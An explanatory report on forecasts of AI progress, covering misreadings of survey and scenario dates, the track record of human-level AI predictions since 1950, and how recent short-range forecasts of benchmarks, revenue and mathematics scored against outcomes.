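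Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey and found that combining responses by median rather than mean gave later dates at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones. Respondents were especially divided about full automation of labour. For 2080 and 2100, many put the probability near zero and many others near 100%, so a pooled figure in the middle reflects very few respondents' views.

Adamczewski's preferred curve uses medians and combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations. It reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103, so the survey behind the widely reported date of 2047 can also support a headline of 2073. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. The reanalysis is therefore a better reason to distrust a single headline year than to replace 2047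 with 2073. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, to show how uncertain the respondents were.

### Three common misreadings

Readers can easily mistake a modal date for a median. *На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that in the *AI 2027* scenario Kokotajlo predicted that AI would surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. That was the writers' modal year, not their median, so readers shouldn't conclude that he thought this more likely than not. In August 2026, Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, an easier milestone than surpassing people at everything.

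People also tend to drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's remark about an intelligence explosion in 2027 without stating, beside the quotation, his group's condition that there be no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a condition can greatly change the overall probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows development, and no chance if somebody does. If a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, the milestone's overall chance is 42% (0.6 × 0.7), so it is more likely than not to miss 2027.

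The third mistake is to read the date of a capability as the date of its economic effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for decision-makers, states that the survey's full automation of labour requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey's instructions rule out that reading. The mistake is tempting because it makes the answers look consistent, by explaining the 69 years between the two dates as the time businesses need to adopt the machines. Catacora's headline has a similar problem, because it presents an estimate of when machines *could* do every job as an estimate of when they *will*. Predicting when jobs will disappear requires a separate forecast of how quickly employers will adopt the technology and what governments will allow.

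### A checklist, applied to one headline

Lifland and colleagues titled their November 2026 post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These are the things to check about that title, with the post's answers.

| What to check | Answer |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the event? | Mainly the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher. The post also has a forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
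| Is it a capability or an effect on society? | A capability; neither milestone requires anyone to lose a job |
| What kind of date is it? | A period in which the forecasters think the event will probably happen, not just their most likely year |
| How probable is it? | "Likely" for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027; 35–65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 |
| What conditions apply? | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
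| How did they get the number? | A small team's judgement, based on several calculations and above all on METR's estimate |

The headline fits the forecast if "happen" means that AI takes over AI research in 2027. If it means that the whole explosion is over by the end of that year, with AI ahead of top experts at virtually everything, the headline is too confident, because the group puts the odds of that close to even. A more careful headline would be "Unless someone deliberately slows development, AI will probably be able to outdo the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027."

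## Predictions of human-level AI from 1950 to 2015

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the first computers, and many of those dates have passed. AI Impacts had counted about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Sceptics of today's timelines tend to quote the same few early predictions, sometimes inaccurately.

### The best-known predictions, graded

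In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser tracked down the original texts of many early predictions, including those of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good. Two other famous sources are *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the mathematician Alan Turing, and *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), a talk by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell.

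| Author and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer can pose as a person so well that an average questioner has at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes | About 2000 | Missed |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | November 1967 | Missed by about 30 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | November 1967 | Missed |
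| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines will set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | It is "more probable than not" that someone will build a machine far beyond any human intellect | End of 2000 | Didn't happen, but he had allowed for that |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation", so by the late 1990s | Missed |
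| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | People will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Probably missed |

Turing's prediction is the most precise. He even specified the computer's memory, a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Modern chatbots can pass his test, but they use far more memory. He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. That is harder to judge because whether people are contradicted depends on whom they are talking to.

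Simon and Newell made four ten-year predictions. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that, in chess, IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. They also predicted that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music. Aesthetic value is a matter of taste, and Simon told the same audience that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions interesting. The last prediction was that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording given by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". It failed even with that generous second option.

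Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" is often dated to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as rough manual work and face-to-face services. This defence is weak, because comparative advantage depends on relative ability, and people would have one even if machines did everything better. Simon was separating what machines could do from what employers would use them for, much as AI Impacts does in its surveys, and his claim about what they could do was wrong.

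The most quotable early prediction may have been fabricated. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. It called Alan Turing "Ronald", and it claimed that a robot could explore the Moon for months, when in fact the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

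Vinge also wrote in his essay that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That looser deadline is four years away.

Pessimists were wrong too, though most of their forecasts are hard to score because they gave no dates. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition, which computers can't have, but computers now translate routinely. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. Strictly, he was describing the programs of 1965 rather than making a prediction. But he also often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the day. If Simon's sentence counts as a miss as worded, so do those statements. Muehlhauser still judges Dreyfus's criticisms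 of 1960s methods to have been largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

### How far the story of repeated hype holds up

Muehlhauser found that from 1956 to about 1973, some AI experts, but not all, promised human-level machines in twenty years. He found that this pattern did not hold in other periods, although it is popularly believed to have continued throughout the field's history.

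The earliest known survey dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of these, 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The first two groups were wrong, but the third and largest could still be right.

Some well-informed people were sceptical. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs began by saying that he was no expert on computers. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, told him that his general picture of computers was "almost completely false", and Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that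 he expected little spectacular progress from simulated networks of neurons in the next decade or two. He also warned that predictions about technology are usually too conservative, because people extrapolate in a straight line when growth is exponential.

By the mid-1970s most researchers had become cautious. In 1977 McCarthy gave a range of five to 500 years for human-level AI. AI Impacts' collection of public predictions contains only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on extrapolating computing power until it matched estimates of the brain's.

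The AI industry boomed in the 1980s, growing from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The boom didn't simply repeat the earlier mistake, because the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. One of them configured customers' computer orders and saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues what would follow if expectations got out of hand.

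Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have been fooled at the time. He thinks he might well have been if he had spent under 15 hours on the subject and talked mainly to Simon, Minsky and other optimists. With more than 40 hours of serious study, he thinks he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce. He acknowledges that he is guessing with the benefit of hindsight.

### What Armstrong and Sotala found

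*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tried to judge the record as a whole. On behalf of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI, two researchers had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year. If they gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for something short of human level, he used it unchanged, so the resulting dates refer to somewhat different events.

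The predictions varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. They also clustered at 16 to 25 years away. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check it during the predictor's career.

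Forecasters can also have an innocent reason for repeating the same interval. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that some reasonable beliefs about AI would lead to the same interval decades later. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Her median forecast is 20 years away, because the chance that it doesn't arrive in that time is 50% (0.966²⁰). If she learns nothing new, she will say "twenty years" in 1970 and again in 2010. Repeating the same interval does suggest that a forecaster isn't learning much from events.

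Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine had named this the Maes-Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT. Maes had reportedly looked up people who predicted that humans would upload their minds to computers, and found that each expected it when they would be about seventy, but nobody kept the data. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's remaining lifespan, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In a cleaned version of the data, AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and the predicted wait, whereas the law implies that older people would expect AI much sooner.

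The paper's most striking claim was that expert predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this claim rested on a spreadsheet error. The data had no column for whether someone was an expert, but it had one for how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as a possible entry. That entry covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who gave reasons were counted among the non-experts. Five people, including Good, appeared on both sides of the comparison.

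Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts predict AI poorly. Experts still disagreed widely, and many past predictions had failed. Research on expertise also gave reason for doubt, because people get good at judgements they make repeatedly and whose results they soon see, and forecasters can't practise this way on a machine that doesn't exist yet.

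When Armstrong redid the comparison with proper groups, their predictions differed a lot. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data were sparse, but they did not support the claim that experts and outsiders make similar predictions.

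### Why optimists dominate the record

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries from the database and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives these median dates for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Number of predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
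| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The samples of six are too small to tell us much. The 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers is more interesting, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests how it could arise. A student who thinks AI will get nowhere for a century is unlikely to choose a career in it, and a researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to specialise in it. People who become experts would then be more optimistic than average before they learned anything about the field. AI Impacts estimated that this bias was probably no larger than the gaps between groups, or about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers.

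It also acknowledged that the AGI researchers might simply have known more. That explanation looks better now than in 2015. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have since moved their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply to 2042, which is closer to the AGI researchers' 2033 than to the outsiders' 2101. This doesn't rule out a bias, because the milestones aren't identical and nobody knows the right answer yet. But a reader who had added twenty years to every AGI researcher's date would have been moving away from where the field's forecasts were heading.

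Early dates also get more publicity. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five will have no reason to. The median of all ten predictions is around 2050, but the median of those that appear in the books is in the 2020s. People also prefer saying surprising things to obvious ones, and someone who expects AI within ten years has more reason to raise the alarm than someone who expects it in a hundred.

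Surveys should suffer less from this bias, because they also collect the opinions of people with nothing exciting to say. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups and found that the surveys gave later dates, by a rough estimate of less than a decade.

The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of its 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search through different social networks might have found quite different dates.

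### "They were wrong before, so they are wrong now"

One version of this argument is sound. Many researchers have predicted, mainly from intuition, that human-level AI was about twenty years away, and all those whose twenty years have passed were wrong. Someone who hears another such prediction, with no better reasons behind it, shouldn't share the forecaster's confidence. Armstrong and Sotala drew roughly this lesson, concluding that people should be much more uncertain about any predicted date, since AI could come earlier than predicted as well as later.

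The failure of past predictions doesn't show that AI must still be far off. If an event happens only once, every prediction that puts it too early fails before it happens, however close it is. In 1996 a sceptic could have pointed out that the computer chess champion Simon and Newell had predicted was 29 years overdue, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next year.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose human-level AI will arrive in either 2032 or 2082. Every prediction of a date before 2026 fails in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the failures don't favour either date. The long wait is some evidence that the problem is hard, whether or not anyone made predictions, and formulas such as Laplace's rule of succession turn that evidence into a probability.

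Counting the failures also exaggerates the evidence. The 15 failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted all failed because one event hadn't happened, so they are weaker evidence than 15 wrong weather forecasts for 15 different days.

Armstrong and Sotala made a subtler use of those 15. The failed predictions had much the same spread of waiting times as the whole collection, so they thought recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts objects that failed predictions are not a fair sample of old ones, because short predictions fail first. Imagine that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, with no AI, six of the nine predictions have failed:

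| Predicted wait | Predictions made | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 3 |
| 20 years | 3 | 2 |
| 30 years | 3 | 1 |

Even if forecasters' habits had not changed, ten-year predictions could make up a third of all predictions but half of the failed ones. Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions matched the whole collection, which suggests that forecasters' habits did change.

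AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times for human-level AI, which counts somewhat against the newer ones if the older methods were bad. The most notorious failures, the six predictions from before 1980, are the least typical of later predictions because they were unusually optimistic. All six gave a wait below the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

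Past failures are most relevant to forecasts that rely on the same reasoning. Some early researchers believed that working out how to play great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. The argument today that AGI must be close because AI has mastered mathematics is similar, so the old failures count heavily against it. They count less against a forecast that extrapolates from years of measurements on many kinds of work, because Simon and Minsky had no such measurements. That kind of forecast could be wrong for other reasons, and its fairest base rate is the track record of similar forecasts.

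Predictions that computers will never do a particular task also have a poor record. Anyone who dismisses later optimists because Minsky's 1967 forecast failed should be equally wary of sceptics who argue as Taube did.

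## How recent forecasts of AI progress have scored

Since 2016, researchers, superforecasters and members of the public have made forecasts of AI progress a few years ahead that are precise enough to score. Most of them underestimated what AI would be able to do, but those who expected little early change in jobs and economic growth have been right so far.

### How to score a probability

In 2022, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025. Superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

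The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Over a set of questions, a forecaster's score is the average of the scores on each question. On this question the superforecasters scored 0.95, which is (1 − 0.023)², and the experts scored 0.84, which is (1 − 0.086)². A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no AI had won gold by then, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

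Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events she calls 10% likely will happen. A single result can't show bad calibration, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Its Brier score is 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²). A forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones will get a lower score, which is better.

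Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters averaged 0.081 on a mixed set of general questions. That figure is not directly comparable with a score on a different set of questions.

### The 2016 survey: about the right pace

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a top-forty song. Researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible for a well-funded lab. Levermore (2023) graded the median answers six and a half years later. A task counted as feasible if a lab could do it within a year of trying, so he graded what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years, leaving a year for the attempt.

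Levermore counted 10 tasks that AI had done, while the researchers' answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to be done 1.5 times sooner (0.29). Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also calls the overall pace they forecast "just right".

A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds. Levermore rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability that the researchers had given, which left 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%:

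| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Done by early 2023 | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80, or 0.21 per task |

Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI had done, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that share in 2016, and the rounding made the researchers' score unfairly worse. But the score is good evidence only that they had the overall pace about right, and weak evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. They did know something about the order, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks.

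The grading is uncertain. Levermore counted only achievements that labs had made public, called some judgements subjective, and was 90% confident that the true number of completed tasks was between 7 and 15. If five more of the tasks given a 10% chance had been completed, the score would be 0.34, worse than giving every task a 50% chance.

AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. They had given AI a 10% chance of proving top-level mathematical theorems by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2066. AI had not done this by early 2023, so the low probability improved their score at that point.

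### The 2022 tournament: too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those were about what AI could do, and both groups had given low probabilities to the results:

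| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models pushed up all four results, so anyone who underestimated that advance was bound to do badly on each of them. Treating the results as independent therefore exaggerates how badly the groups did. It puts the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

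Experts look better than superforecasters on AI, but they did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, experts expected more from new technology than superforecasters did, so their better result on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology that turned out to be right about AI.

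Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat either of two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend formula. Forecasters should therefore have to beat that formula to get credit for skill at short-range prediction.

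Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an older Metaculus contest with cash prizes also tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability).

### The AI Digest survey: good on benchmarks, far too low on revenue

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI a year later. The 421 participants came mostly through X and the site's newsletter and were not a representative sample. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results, half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

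| Question | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
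| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% looks almost perfect, partly by luck. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that o3's score of 24% was already above the median that earlier entrants had forecast for the end of 2025. Later entrants forecast much higher scores, so the overall median combines early forecasts that were much too low with later ones that were probably somewhat too high.

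Forecasts generally underestimated AI progress, but they overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress on that benchmark than occurred, as the AI Futures Project acknowledged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% each time. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give much help to a beginner trying to make a biological weapon.

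The revenue forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year. The forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI even though they expected it to transform the world soon.

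### The expert panel: forecasts for 2030 reached by 2026

The best-designed exercise is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its first three rounds, with 339 experts. They adjusted the results for differences between experts who joined and those who didn't. They decided in advance how each question would be resolved and tied part of the pay to accuracy, using scoring rules under which people do best by stating their real beliefs. By contrast, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed were paid the same whether they were right or wrong.

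Many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040, but events have already overtaken some of the answers:

| Question | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% shortly after the round closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's benchmark | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
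| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current monthly rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath result and both revenue figures come from Todd. The LiveCodeBench figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The LiveCodeBench result is imprecise because, according to a reader's comment there, the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

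The METR forecast may be the most revealing, because the panellists made it in April and May 2026, after more than a year of surprises. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the round opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the round closed, METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that nearly matched what the median expert expected by the end of December. Although the experts had raised their expectations, they apparently still forecast too little progress.

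Forecasters also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. About 23% of the experts expected a FrontierMath score of at least 90% by 2030, and the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by then. Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. A policymaker who had consulted one panellist at random could have heard a forecast much better or much worse than the median.

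### The miss in mathematics

The clearest miss is a forecast from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. These are seven famous maths problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one since the list appeared in 2000. OpenAI published a solution to another, on the equations of fluid flow, 21 months after the survey. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, OpenAI's model took 88 hours, with thousands of AI agents working in parallel. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related equations with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of copying their approach. OpenAI denied having any access to their work, which was also AI-assisted.

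A median forecast of 2054 didn't rule out 2026. Someone who thought the breakthrough had the same chance of happening each year until it came, and a 50% chance of happening by 2054, would have put about a 4% chance on the first 21 months. A breakthrough that early should surprise forecasters, but it doesn't prove that they reasoned badly.

The expert panel did better, though it had an easier question, which also counted AI giving substantial help with a solution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) has the median expert's probabilities from August and September 2025. The table scores them against OpenAI's September 2026 solution, which came before all three deadlines:

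| Deadline | Median expert's probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |

The forecast for 2040 scores well only because it allowed so much time. It would have been little help to someone deciding whether mathematics departments should prepare for AI in 2026.

Todd, a panel member, gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". He hadn't expected AI to solve the FrontierMath problems so quickly, and had thought that problems needing new ideas might be much harder for it than hard problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance in mathematics. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

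The surveyed researchers also expected events in a different order from what happened. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, 12 years before their date for AI solving a Millennium-class problem. Those dates aren't strictly contradictory, since a machine could outdo every living mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that none of them has solved. But OpenAI's solution came while people still did many ordinary tasks better than AI, so it is weaker evidence that human-level AI is close than most researchers would have assumed in 2024.

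### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but by months rather than years.

Todd is only one grader, and some of the forecasts he graded were his own. In March 2025 he published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so he had a personal interest in finding that progress was fast. He also chose which forecasts to compare. But he marks himself down too. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 40% a year before that. Of the five formal forecasts of his own that he graded, three were within the range he had given and two were much too slow.

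Other graders' evidence supports parts of the ranking. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to all four AI results. In the panel's first rounds, the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median expert expected 75%. The order of superforecasters and experts may change, however. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040 almost twice as much as experts did between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and they now give slightly earlier dates for AGI than experts do.

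Todd's explanation of his own errors probably applies to other forecasters. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread the percentages. When an ability is growing steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to treat it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

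### Jobs, growth and "AI as Normal Technology"

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while", even though he thought AGI might be five years away.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known explanation of why AI's effects should come slowly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products and spreading those products through society. Inventions can come quickly, but products spread slowly because organisations have to retrain people, rearrange work, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy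 regulators. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, and to spread most slowly where errors are dangerous, as in medicine. They also warn that benchmarks mostly measure what is easy to test, so an AI that passes the bar exam may still be unable to do a lawyer's job.

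Some of the record fits this account well. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. She graded them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), with AI models doing much of the checking. AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics. It had solved every problem at the 2026 Olympiad, although she had given it only an 80% chance of solving the hardest one. But she could find no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, which she had also thought 80% likely. AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she had thought 20% likely. Planning a wedding is no harder intellectually than the Olympiad, but caterers change their prices, guests reply late, and there is no answer sheet to check the plan against.

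In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a similar gap inside the AI companies. Using data released by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of task length at the same success rate are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because staff delegate harder work as AI improves, which would make the success rate understate the improvement. Even so, a gap this large makes it unsafe to treat benchmark results as a measure of useful work.

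Revenue fits less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly. Customers' spending on AI grew faster than almost anyone predicted, including enthusiasts. In an earlier post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that the three companies' revenue would reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025, which was too low by almost half. Adoption also ran a little ahead of forecasts. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the real figure as 5.7%. These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because heavy use by programmers could produce a lot of revenue without much effect on the rest of the economy, but they do suggest that the spread of AI is not slow in every respect.

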